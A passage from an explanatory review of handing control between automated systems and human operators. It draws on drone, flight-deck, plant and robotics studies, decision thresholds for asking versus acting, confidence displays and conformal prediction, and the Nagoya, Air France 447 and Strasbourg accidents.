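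*Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System* (Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) applied it to a design for one person commanding up to thirty uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator could give a goal, a task, part of a plan or a constraint, and leave the rest to the software. The task delegated also determined what the system displayed. An operator who has delegated a task needs to know whether it is on track, but usually not every heading and altitude along the way.

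The design included two ideas that would suit a refinery equally well. Operators could insert decision points when planning, so that a request for approval would arrive when they expected it. The system would also list relevant kinds of information it had not taken into account. For the failed pump, the "OK?" prompt might add that AEGIS had no data on the backup pump's recent repairs, which the operator might know about. Whitlow and colleagues present all this as a vision and report no test of it. A named plan could make matters worse if the software filled in a detail differently than the operator assumed, which is the kind of conflict that pilots missed most often.

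### Supervising a fleet of drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which the operator delegates a plan and edits parts of it. The operator wears a headset that shows a miniature three-dimensional city with drones inspecting the buildings. Each drone follows its own inspection route until the operator redraws the route or flies the drone by hand. The operator can fly only one drone at a time, while the rest carry on or hold their position. A drone returns to automatic inspection when it reaches the end of a redrawn route.

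During the handover of a single drone, the operator could lose sight of the whole fleet. In early versions, selecting a drone made the display zoom in, rotate and follow it. Pilots found they lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom.

Six experienced drone pilots each supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused the simulation to ask the pilots what was happening.

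| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of individual drones fell sharply as their number rose from 5 to 10, while awareness of the mission changed much less. The drop in points per drone is less worrying than it looks, because the site had only 532 points and 15 drones could average at most about 35 each even with perfect supervision.

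With 5 drones, the pilots intervened more and adjusted routes to finish buildings sooner. With 15, they mostly left the drones alone and dealt with alerts, much as the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey tended to prefer management by exception when they were busy. One pilot instead redrew routes before takeoff, when there was still time to think.

Xu and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They did not compare FleetScape with another interface, so the results are better evidence about fleet size than about whether this way of dividing the work is better than another. Larger fleets also had more navigation failures, which makes it hard to separate the effect of extra drones from that of extra faults.

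Several pilots wanted more planning before takeoff, and some wanted to command drones in groups, such as all those working on one building. This would bring FleetScape closer to a playbook, but Xu and colleagues caution that drones in a group may be in different states. An order to inspect the next building would have to leave out a drone with a nearly empty battery, and the operator would need to know that the drone was left out.

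## Showing uncertainty and asking the operator

When a system's diagnosis or its estimate of what the operator wants is uncertain, it can act anyway, ask the operator, or wait. Too many questions take up the operator's time, but asking too rarely leads to mistakes that a short question would have prevented. In uncertainty-aware dialogue, the system reports its confidence and uses it to choose among these options.

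### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The usual way to choose between acting, asking the user, and doing nothing comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

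The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which works like the expected loss in the takeoff model but counts gains as well. Let p be the chance that the operator wants the action. Then

expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if not wanted)

and the equations for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose a plant computer suspects that a pump is failing and could start the backup. The values are illustrative.

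| Option | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the backup | 10 | −30 | 40p − 30 |
| Ask the operator | 8 | −1 | 9p − 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth slightly less than acting when the operator wants the backup pump, because the answer takes time. When the operator doesn't want it, the question is only a small nuisance. If p is the probability that the operator wants the pump, the expected value is 40p − 30 for acting, 9p − 1 for asking and 0 for doing nothing. Asking therefore beats doing nothing when p is above 1/9, or about 0.11, and acting beats asking when p is above 29/31, or about 0.94. The computer should ask when p is between these two values. If it can't ask, it should start the pump when p is above 0.75.

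If a slow answer cuts the value of asking from 8 to 2, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.78.

| Chance that the operator wants the backup | Best choice if the answer is quick | Best choice if the answer is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.20 | Ask | Do nothing |
| 0.60 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.85 | Ask | Start the backup |
| 0.97 | Start the backup | Start the backup |

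At 0.85 the computer now starts the pump without asking, although its diagnosis is no better than before. If the value of asking fell below a third of a point, the computer would never ask. This may give the best result on average, but the computer then acts alone most often when operators are busiest and least likely to catch a mistake. A designer who finds that unacceptable can require approval for particular actions, whatever the probability.

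Scoring inaction at zero is also generous. If leaving a failing pump alone lost 20 points, the computer should start asking at a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.11. Horvitz similarly notes that hurried users lose more when a system fails to help. He adds that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which is a reason to require a higher probability before acting.

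These values are the weakest part of the method. An email assistant's wrong guess takes a few clicks to correct, but it is hard to say how many needless questions are as bad as one wrongly started pump. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly, but any threshold still implies some set of values, which an assessor can work out from it. For example, a threshold of 0.94 for acting implies that a wrong start is about 15 times as bad as the delay from asking.

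LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A plant computer that was unsure could similarly open the valves around the backup pump without starting it. LookOut also had a manual mode in which a small mark showed when it would have acted. Running a plant computer in such a mode for a few weeks would show how often operators agree with it before it is allowed to act.

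### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also display its confidence and leave the decision to the operator. Inagaki notes that an expert system can list several possible diagnoses with its degree of belief in each (level 2 or 3 on the ten-level scale) or show only the most likely one (level 4). A single diagnosis is quicker to read, but the operator can't tell whether the system rated it above the alternative by 95 percent to 5 or by 51 to 49.

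*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on confidence displays. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle icing on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence, updated continually. Taylor's briefing on trust in automation describes the display as showing both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

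The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. So they relied on the aid more appropriately, at least in this task. The reversals are the most interesting result for handover, because extra time is not enough for a crew with a wrong diagnosis.

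An operator needs to know more than an aid's overall reliability to decide when to follow it. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time in easy cases and 65 percent in equally common hard ones, or 80 percent overall, while the pilot alone is right 75 percent of the time in both. A pilot who always follows the aid is right in 80 percent of cases, and one who follows it only in the easy cases is right in 85 percent. But if the pilot alone were right only 60 percent of the time in hard cases, it would be better to follow the aid even when its confidence was low. A confidence display therefore helps most when the operator has another way of finding the answer.

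Whether a display reports conditions or gives commands also matters. In another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display improved pilots' handling of the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially when it came from the command display.

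Takeoff advice seems to show the opposite, since a direct "Go" or "Abort" worked better than an engine-failure caution. This is probably because the diagnosis is easier. Once an engine has failed, a simple speed rule settles the decision, while an icing aid has to infer the problem from indirect signs. A direct command is therefore a better choice when the system is rarely wrong and the operator has almost no time.

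Operators may stop looking at a confidence figure that is always on the screen. Taylor cites a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada, who advise showing cues about trust only when the person's trust clearly needs correcting. In their study, any kind of cue was better than none. But the system then has to estimate when someone trusts it too much, and that estimate can also be wrong.

### Graded alarms

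An ordinary alarm turns a probability into a yes or no. A graded or likelihood alarm keeps some of the information about that probability, for example by using one signal for a possible fault and another for a probable one. The collision-avoidance system on airliners already does a version of this, first drawing attention to nearby traffic and giving an instruction only if the danger grows.

Grading alarms by likelihood helps because serious faults are rare, so a sensitive system's alarms are usually false. Suppose a plant gets 100 alarms of one kind and only 20 are real. An operator who treats them all alike wastes effort on the other 80. If the system sorts them into 20 "probable" alarms, 14 of them real, and 80 "possible" ones, 6 of them real, the operator can deal with the probable ones immediately and find 70 percent of the faults with a fifth of the work. But the other six faults are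 in a group where 74 of the 80 alarms are false, and a busy operator may never get to them.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced likelihood alarms in 1988 in an experiment that combined a tracking task with monitoring. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load. Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. Three-level alerts brought no benefit over two-level alerts.

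More alarm levels are worth adding only if each one calls for a different response. If the operator has to check the same gauge after a "possible" alarm as after a "probable" one, the two levels differ mainly in how soon the operator should check it.

### Asking the operator or predicting what they want

Every question takes some of the operator's time. In the queue model applied earlier to Toledo's alarms, five extra ten-second questions every ten minutes would raise the average wait from 65 seconds to 190.

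Alternatively, the system can predict what the operator will do and fit its own work around that. Inagaki describes how a model can do this by checking the operator's actions against known procedures. When an action fits none of them, the system looks for a plan that would explain the action and serve a known goal. If it finds one, it predicts that the operator will carry out the rest of that plan. Otherwise, it treats the action as a possible error.

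Greenstein and Revesman (1986), in *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*, compared explicit communication, in which operators tell the computer their plans, with prediction, in which the computer relies on a model of the operator. The value of communication depended on how much time operators had to spend on it, while the value of prediction depended on how accurate the model was and how the computer used it to divide the work. Even a modestly accurate model could improve performance, which is encouraging because good models of operators are hard to build. However, the results come from computer simulations, so no operator had to deal with a wrong prediction.

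Most of the evidence from studies with people comes from robotics. Shah (2011) compared a robot that adapted to its human partner with one that the partner commanded aloud, step by step. The adapting robot cut the person's idle time by 85 percent. Some of that gain is probably due to the slowness of the alternative, because commanding every step is about the most demanding form of dialogue.

The refinery system AEGIS had the same problem when it relied on operators to mark finished steps. Prediction spares operators that work but assumes they will behave as they have before. They may not in an unfamiliar emergency, when the stakes are higher. A sensible division is for the system to predict routine matters, such as which screen the operator will need next, and to ask before taking an action that would be hard to undo.

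### How current systems decide when to ask

Horvitz's thresholds work only if the probabilities are right. Conformal prediction is a method that needs less from them. It keeps a set of options large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, and the system asks when more than one option remains. It works like this:

1. Engineers collect cases with known right answers that the model has not trained on. For each case, they note the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
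2. They choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10 percent, and use these cases to find a cut-off that the right answer nearly always reaches.
3. In a new case, the system keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the system acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers have 19 past upsets and accept an error rate of 10 percent. The cut-off is the 18th highest of the 19 noted probabilities, because 90 percent of (19 + 1) is 18. If the cut-off is 0.15 and, in a new upset, the model gives 0.62 to starting the backup pump, 0.23 to cutting the feed, 0.10 to shutting down and 0.05 to waiting, the system asks the operator to choose between the first two. If the backup pump had scored 0.88, it would have been the only option to reach the cut-off, and the system would have started it.

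In the long run, the set contains the right answer at least 90 percent of the time, even if the model is badly overconfident. A poor model produces larger sets, so the operator has to answer more questions. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, so a plant that changes its feed or equipment may have to collect cases again.

The 90 percent is also an average over all cases, including those in which the system asks the operator. If the system acts alone half the time, all the errors could fall in that half, and up to 20 percent of the actions it takes alone would be wrong. If serious upsets make up 1 percent of cases, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet the target.

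Engineers can calibrate separately for serious upsets, but lower error rates require more cases. With 19 cases, the lowest error rate the method can offer is 5 percent. A rate of 1 percent needs at least 99 cases, and 0.1 percent needs 999. If there are too few cases for the chosen rate, the system has to keep every option, so it always asks the operator. No well-run plant has had 999 serious upsets, so most of the cases would have to come from a simulator.

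Conformal prediction also does not account for the consequences of mistakes unless the designer chooses a stricter error rate for riskier decisions. To choose that rate, the designer has to judge how much worse one mistake is than another, which is the question Horvitz raised.

The method became well known in robotics through *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), by Ren and colleagues. They used a language model to propose next steps for a robot, and conformal prediction to select which ones to keep. If a person told the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there was a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot could ask which one the person meant. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, point out that this approach assumes the robot can stop and wait for a person. That is reasonable in a kitchen, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a reactor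 may continue to heat up.

Their own system, for small uncrewed vessels, checks for unfamiliar situations rather than doubt between options. A fast monitor compares the camera image with earlier experience. If the scene looks unusual, the monitor alerts the operator and calls a slower model that can interpret images and text. That model chooses one short, cautious path from a numbered set or holds the vessel in position.

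The researchers tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a person in the water, a flag marking divers or an unusual sign. They ran the model three times per scene and took the majority choice. In 68 percent of the scenes, at least 60 percent of human raters found that choice acceptable, compared with 45 percent of scenes for always holding position. With only 40 scenes, both figures are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

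### Whether a language model's confidence is trustworthy

A system is calibrated if the things it calls 80 percent likely turn out to be true 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before it was trained as an assistant, and less so afterwards. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident when asked to state their confidence. Those models are now several generations old, and calibration on exam questions is a poor guide to calibration during plant upsets. Designers therefore have to measure calibration for the particular model and task, and again whenever the model changes.

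Overconfidence is harmful in Horvitz's scheme because the system skips the question that would have caught the mistake. Suppose the model in the pump example gives a probability of 96 percent when the true chance is 80 percent. The system then starts the backup without asking, which has an expected value of 2, compared with 6.2 for asking.

A fluent explanation isn't good evidence either. Christensen and colleagues looked at the quarter of responses that showed the least understanding of the scene. Some still gave plausible advice, such as to slow down and keep clear, without recognising the hazard. An operator would have little reason to doubt such advice. The models did worst with small, subtle cues, and 64 percent of the responses to the diver flag fell into this bottom quarter.

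Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that a system can be well calibrated within a picture of the task that leaves out something important. Suppose a plant computer knows six reasons for a falling flow and is 97 percent sure that the pump has failed. If the real cause is a faulty gauge, which isn't on its list, the 97 percent only compares pump failure with five other wrong explanations. The system shows no uncertainty, so it goes ahead, and its action may hide the evidence that it was wrong.

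Ren and colleagues partly dealt with this by including "an option not listed here" among the robot's choices. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes can also partly help. Neither helps when an unknown fault looks exactly like a known one, which is a reason to show the operator the readings behind a diagnosis as well as the system's confidence in it.

### Tests with students, pilots and vessel operators

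Three recent studies had people work with systems that advise or act in an emergency. None tested a full uncertainty-aware dialogue, in which the system estimates its own uncertainty and uses that estimate to decide whether to act, ask or wait. AdaptiveCoPilot did not either, since it adapted to the pilot's state and not to its own uncertainty. It is therefore still unknown whether experienced plant operators or airline crews would do better with such a dialogue than with ordinary alarms and procedures.

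The largest of the three used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23 and analysed the data from 87 of them. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI aid. The aid detected faults early, explained what they could lead to, and gave a shortened procedure suited to the situation.

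| Scenario | Difference between the group with the AI aid and the group with on-screen procedures |
|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings |
| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged, no other significant difference |

The improvements in the two simpler scenarios are large enough to take seriously. But the researchers timed reactions from the start of the fault, so an aid that detects faults early would shorten reaction times even if it did not improve the operator's judgement. The proportion of people who failed to control the situation did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios.

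In the alarm flood, sorting the alarms by priority helped more than the AI aid. The group with sorted alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group without, but this was one of about 30 comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Better alarms still look like the first thing to buy for a plant with limited money. The experiment compared having an aid with having none, so it can't show whether displaying the aid's confidence would have helped.

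In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) had four pilots try a more active assistant in a simulator. Each pilot flew alone, as if the other pilot had become incapacitated, and had to deal with an overheating engine in cruise. The assistant followed a script to work through the engine-shutdown checklist by itself. It displayed each step with a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds, during which the pilot could stop it. In some scenarios, it also read the steps aloud or moved the throttle lever.

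The pilots liked the idea of help with the checklist but felt rushed. Watching the assistant took attention away from flying the aircraft, arranging a descent and talking to air traffic control. Some wanted longer delays, though one said that with a long countdown "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else". Another suggestion was a button to start the assistant when the pilot was ready.

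The delays came from the pilots' own estimates, made in workshops before the test, of how long each step took. Those estimates were too short once the pilots also had to fly an aircraft. Designers should therefore be cautious about setting a veto time from estimates that experts make without doing the task.

Several complaints were about what the assistant did not communicate. One pilot watched a countdown finish before realising that the step was the pilot's to do. Pilots could not stop one step without switching off the whole assistant, and a pilot who took over had to work out which half of the checklist was complete. The pilots also missed cross-checking with a colleague before moving a critical switch, such as the one that cuts off fuel to an engine. They disliked the spoken checklist because it could drown out the radio, and generally preferred tones, with speech only for important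 events. This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what these pilots wanted but not whether having it would have made their flying safer.

Christensen and colleagues tested their vessel system in five sessions on the water, with operators supervising from shore. A researcher raised each alert by hand, so the trial did not test whether the system could detect that it needed help. The model then took about 30 seconds to choose a path and explain it, which is a long wait. Faster models had interpreted the test scenes nearly as well in six or seven seconds.

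The operators took over and docked safely each time. Under time pressure, they wanted a permanent, obvious sign of who was in control, and a few words instead of a dense explanation. They also disliked switching between the map and the camera, and asked for the hazard's label, distance and direction to appear on the camera image. It would also have helped to show when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it.

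## Transferring control in stages

The vessel operators wanted a permanent sign of who was in control. In a handover, the receiving party also needs the control signal, such as a valve position. It needs to know the current mode and goal, what the other party has already done, and who is now responsible for the outcome.

### Passing the control signal without a jump

Process plants have a standard solution for the control signal, which engineers call bumpless transfer. Suppose an operator is heating a vessel by hand with the steam valve 62 percent open, and the temperature is 5 degrees below its target. These figures are illustrative. An automatic controller on standby calculates the valve position as

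valve position = gain × error + stored integral term

The gain, here 2 percent per degree, sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The integral term builds up from past errors and still holds 30 percent from the controller's last run.

| | Gain × error | Integral term | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in manual | | | 62% |
| Switch to automatic, no preparation | 10% | 30% | 40% |
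| Switch after resetting the integral term | 10% | 52% | 62% |

Without a reset of the integral term, the valve would close by 22 points at the handover, while the vessel is too cold. Resetting the term to 62 − 10 = 52 percent removes the jump. The controller then starts from the operator's valve position and opens the valve further for as long as the temperature stays low. When control passes from automatic to manual, the manual setting starts at the last automatic position.

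A controller can take over smoothly and still have the wrong target. If the operator was deliberately keeping the vessel 5 degrees below the controller's target, the controller would start at 62 percent and then gradually warm the vessel back up. Some controllers avoid this by taking the current temperature as their new target, but they may then hold a temperature that nobody chose, so someone still has to check the target.

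### Blending the two inputs

Control can also fade from one party to the other:

output = share × operator's input + (1 − share) × controller's input

If the operator's share of control falls from 1 to 0 over a minute, the unprepared controller moves the valve gradually from 62 to 40 percent instead of suddenly. That gives people time to notice the mismatch but doesn't correct it. Blending is worse when the operator and controller have different goals. If the operator wants the valve at 20 percent to cool the vessel and the controller is set to open it to 80 percent to heat the vessel, an equal blend gives 50 percent, which achieves neither goal.

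The crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 shows how the effects of a conflict between pilot and autopilot can build up. The first officer accidentally triggered a go-around, which abandons the landing. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, both autopilots came on in go-around mode 13 seconds later and stayed on for 30 seconds. The first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tailplane, while the autopilots tilted the whole tailplane to raise the nose. In about 18 seconds the tailplane moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

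The two inputs partly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending towards the runway. The tailplane now acted rather like the controller's integral term, a stored correction that the next person to take over would inherit. The captain took the controls about 14 seconds after the autopilots went off, with the tailplane still at 12.3 degrees. He then decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled, and crashed 43 seconds after he took over, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

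Force feedback is supposed to prevent this kind of conflict by letting a person feel through the stick or wheel what the automation is doing. At Nagoya the wheel resisted strongly, but the first officer kept pushing because the captain had told him to correct the descent. He could feel that something opposed him, but the force didn't show him what the automation was doing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also found that the aircraft had no warning that directly alerted the crew to the tailplane's position.

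Airbus had already issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet made it on this aircraft. The autopilots came on at about 1,040 feet, so the modification would probably have ended the conflict early. The French authorities made the modification compulsory that August.

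### Returning one function at a time

Pilots often take back control of the lateral and vertical paths separately, which lets them concentrate on one at a time. Staging is risky when functions strongly affect each other, so those functions should be handed over together. At Nagoya, the pilots had already taken back pitch when automatic stall protection increased the thrust. The aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the extra thrust pushed the nose up further and left less time to recover.

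A person can also keep a single decision and leave the rest to the automation. Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots*, tested this on a simulated vehicle that can drive on roads and take off vertically. Six people without flight training each made 48 landing approaches: 16 flying by hand, 16 as passengers while the automation decided and landed, and 16 deciding whether to land while the automation flew. Half the landing sites were clear. The others had an obstacle or unstable ground, which the vehicle's sensors could not recognise.

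| Average result | Person only | Automation only | Person decides, automation flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 60) | 21.4 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Distance from centre of landing site | 11.7 m | 1.6 m | 1.4 m |
| Time to land | 94 s | 66 s | 65 s |
| Wrong decisions to land or abort | 1.0% | 37.9% | 3.2% |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Together, the person and the automation were about as precise as the automation alone and almost as good at deciding as the person alone. The automation's 37.9 percent error rate is weak evidence about real systems, because the researchers had largely fixed it in advance. In six of every 16 approaches (37.5 percent), the ground was unstable or the researchers had planted a sensor mistake.

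People decided later when they had help, which is the more useful result for handover. At clear sites they were 65 metres away on average when they committed to landing, compared with 150 metres when flying by hand, because they waited for the scanner to confirm what they saw. The difference is about six seconds at the planned speed of 50 km/h. When the scanner missed an obstacle, three of the six waited for its warning before aborting the landing themselves.

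### Lowering the automation's level first

The same vehicle has four control modes. The operator can press a button for a goal such as "go home", select a route, set the speed, heading and altitude, or steer with a wheel and pedals. These modes could serve as the stages of a handover, with the operator choosing headings for a while before having to steer. The experiment didn't test this, because each approach used one arrangement from start to finish.

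Dorneich and colleagues compare good automation to a horse, an idea they take from earlier NASA work. A horse that is unsure of the way may slow down and try to get its rider involved again. Slowing down matters because each step of a staged release takes time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to settle into each of three lower modes, the release takes a minute. That is reasonable when the system can detect a limit in advance, such as bad weather ahead, but not when a sensor has just failed.

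Sometimes the system can keep control of the task. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that an air traffic system consult the controller about the one decision it cannot make. In their example, two aircraft will pass less than the required five nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them right, but this would take it closer to the next controller's airspace than the rules allow, and the system has no authority to ask that controller for an exception.

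Nylin and colleagues propose that the system ask its own controller whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 miles closer to the boundary than normal, and add that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller, who normally works with plans and goals, then only has to decide whether to arrange the exception, and the system carries out the turn. If the system instead asked whether to turn the aircraft left or right, the controller would have to study the whole conflict.

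In this design, the timing of a question matters as much as its wording. The system works out when it needs an answer and always asks early enough to give the controller a fixed minimum time to respond. The controller sets how far ahead the system may ask. Within those limits, the system picks a quiet moment by tracking the controller's eye movements and use of the equipment.

Nylin and colleagues intend the design only for situations where a missed answer reduces efficiency but not safety. They developed it using one scripted scenario and did not test it with controllers. Even a good question could mislead a controller if it left out something important. A controller who trusts the statement about traffic across the boundary may not check it, and would then approve a mistake that a full review might have caught.

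### A sudden disconnection

Air France Flight 447 lost its automation without any such preparation. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer protections. The co-pilot who was flying said "I have the controls".

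Part of the transfer was bumpless, because the aircraft locks the engines at their last thrust setting when the automatic thrust disconnects. But the pilot did not know why he suddenly had control. He pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft had climbed and lost about 50 knots. It later stalled and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. FlightGlobal quotes the report as attributing the excessive control movements to startle and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by a lack of training in delicate flying at high altitude.

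A graded handover might have helped. Automation could in principle have held the existing pitch and thrust without an airspeed reading for half a minute while the crew worked out what had failed. It would have had to handle turbulence and check that its other sensors were working. A graded handover also would not have solved everything, because the crew never recognised the stall, even though the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

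The two co-pilots also handled the transfer of control between themselves badly. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the one who was not flying said "controls to the left" and took priority without the standard callout. The other took it back almost immediately, also without a callout. Two minutes later they were both moving their side-sticks. The sticks on this aircraft are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing, and the computers add the two inputs together.

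### Two ideas of the active mode

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot was flying the aircraft down at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the intended rate. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found no sign that the crew had noticed how steep the descent was.

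The pilots could order a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and display, with a button to switch between them, and an angle of 3.3 degrees looked much like a speed of 3,300 feet a minute on the display. The Commission of Investigation thought the crew had probably confused the two modes. It could not rule out that they had entered the wrong number, and considered a fault in the control unit very improbable.

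The flight director, which displays guidance for following the selected path, did not reveal the error. Its bars were centred because the aircraft was doing exactly what the autopilot had been set to do, and pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well. The symbols differed between the two modes, but the crew had too little experience of the aircraft, 162 hours in the captain's case, to connect the symbols with the modes automatically.

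On many aircraft the throttle levers move with the automatic thrust, but on the A320 they stay still. The Commission of Investigation considered whether the pilots might have felt the problem through moving levers, and concluded that these would have helped very little. The levers would have moved in the expected direction and stopped only about a fifth of their range from the normal position. Like the resistance in the wheel at Nagoya, this is a reason not to rely on touch alone to show that the automation has the wrong goal.

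The investigators recommended showing the target angle or speed on the main flight display in unambiguous units. They also found two similar incidents in which a ground proximity warning had alerted the crew that the active descent mode was not the one they thought. The aircraft at Strasbourg did not have this warning system.

### Giving control back to the system

When a person hands control back, the system has to detect what changed while the person was in control. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, describes early NASA work on this problem from 1997, using a robot on a simulated space station. The robot already had sensor checks to confirm that its own actions had worked. The team kept those checks separate from the commands that move the robot, so the checks kept running when a person took over.

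In one example, the robot has to pick up a light and put it in a pouch, and the user takes over the grasp:

1. The user commands the right arm by mistake, and it picks up a fire extinguisher.
2. The robot is waiting for the left arm to grasp the light, so it does not go on to the next step.
3. The user notices the mistake and makes the left arm grasp the light.
4. The robot detects the correct grasp, takes over again and puts the light away.
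5. It also checks its other arm and finds the fire extinguisher, which it can put down when the user tells it to.

The fifth step is the hard part. If the robot checked only whether the task was complete, it would continue without noticing a fire extinguisher in its other hand. Checking everything would be slow, so the robot checks what the person's action is likely to have affected. After any grasp, for example, it looks at all its arms.

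This saves people from marking each completed step, which refinery operators using AEGIS had resisted doing. But the designer has to guess which side effects are likely, and the robot may miss the rest. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore also call for regular checks for unexpected changes and a way for people to report what the sensors cannot detect. In a plant, for example, someone would need to report the position of a hand valve that has no position sensor before the controller resumed. The work was at an early stage, and the paper gives no measurements of how often the robot resumed correctly.

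### Whether shared control blurs who is flying

The main objection to blending and other forms of shared control is that it may be unclear who is flying. The Nagoya crash and the simultaneous stick movements on Flight 447 both support this objection. Taking turns does not solve the whole problem. Before the Strasbourg crash, the autopilot alone controlled the descent, but the crew still misunderstood what it was doing.

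One answer is a clearer mode display. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) argues that automation should show its current state, any change it is about to make, and any expected change it cannot make because the conditions are wrong. This would address the confusion at Strasbourg better than that at Nagoya, where the captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode and repeatedly warned the first officer about it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the Nagoya crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what would happen if they pushed against the autopilot, and it partly blamed unclear manuals. A mode display should therefore also show how to leave the mode.

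Spoken confirmation helps to settle who has control. One person offers control and the other accepts aloud, so a silent change like those on Flight 447 clearly breaks the procedure. The exchange takes little effort, and plants can also use it between the control room and field staff. But "I have the controls" does not show that the speaker knows what state the aircraft is in. In a planned handover, the person taking over should preferably also state the mode and the target. In an emergency, there may be time only to say "I have the controls".

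The strongest protection is probably to name one party whose input takes priority when the two disagree. The Nagoya modification did this by making the autopilot disconnect when the pilot pushed hard enough. A plant could use a similar rule. For example, the controller might blend its input with the operator's while the two differ by no more than 5 percentage points of valve opening. Beyond that, the operator's setting would take priority, and the controller would go to standby and trigger an alarm.

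The threshold needs testing, because a low one could turn off the automation when someone only meant to make a small correction, while a high one would let a conflict build up. The alarm is essential in either case, because without it an operator who had nudged the valve could walk away believing the controller was still regulating the temperature.

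## Planning for an operator who does not answer

A graded handover still needs someone to receive it. The operator may be out on the plant, busy with a worse problem or asleep, or the message may never have arrived. The system can wait until somebody answers, or wait for a fixed time and then act, but both of these simple rules can fail badly.

### Meetings that nobody confirmed

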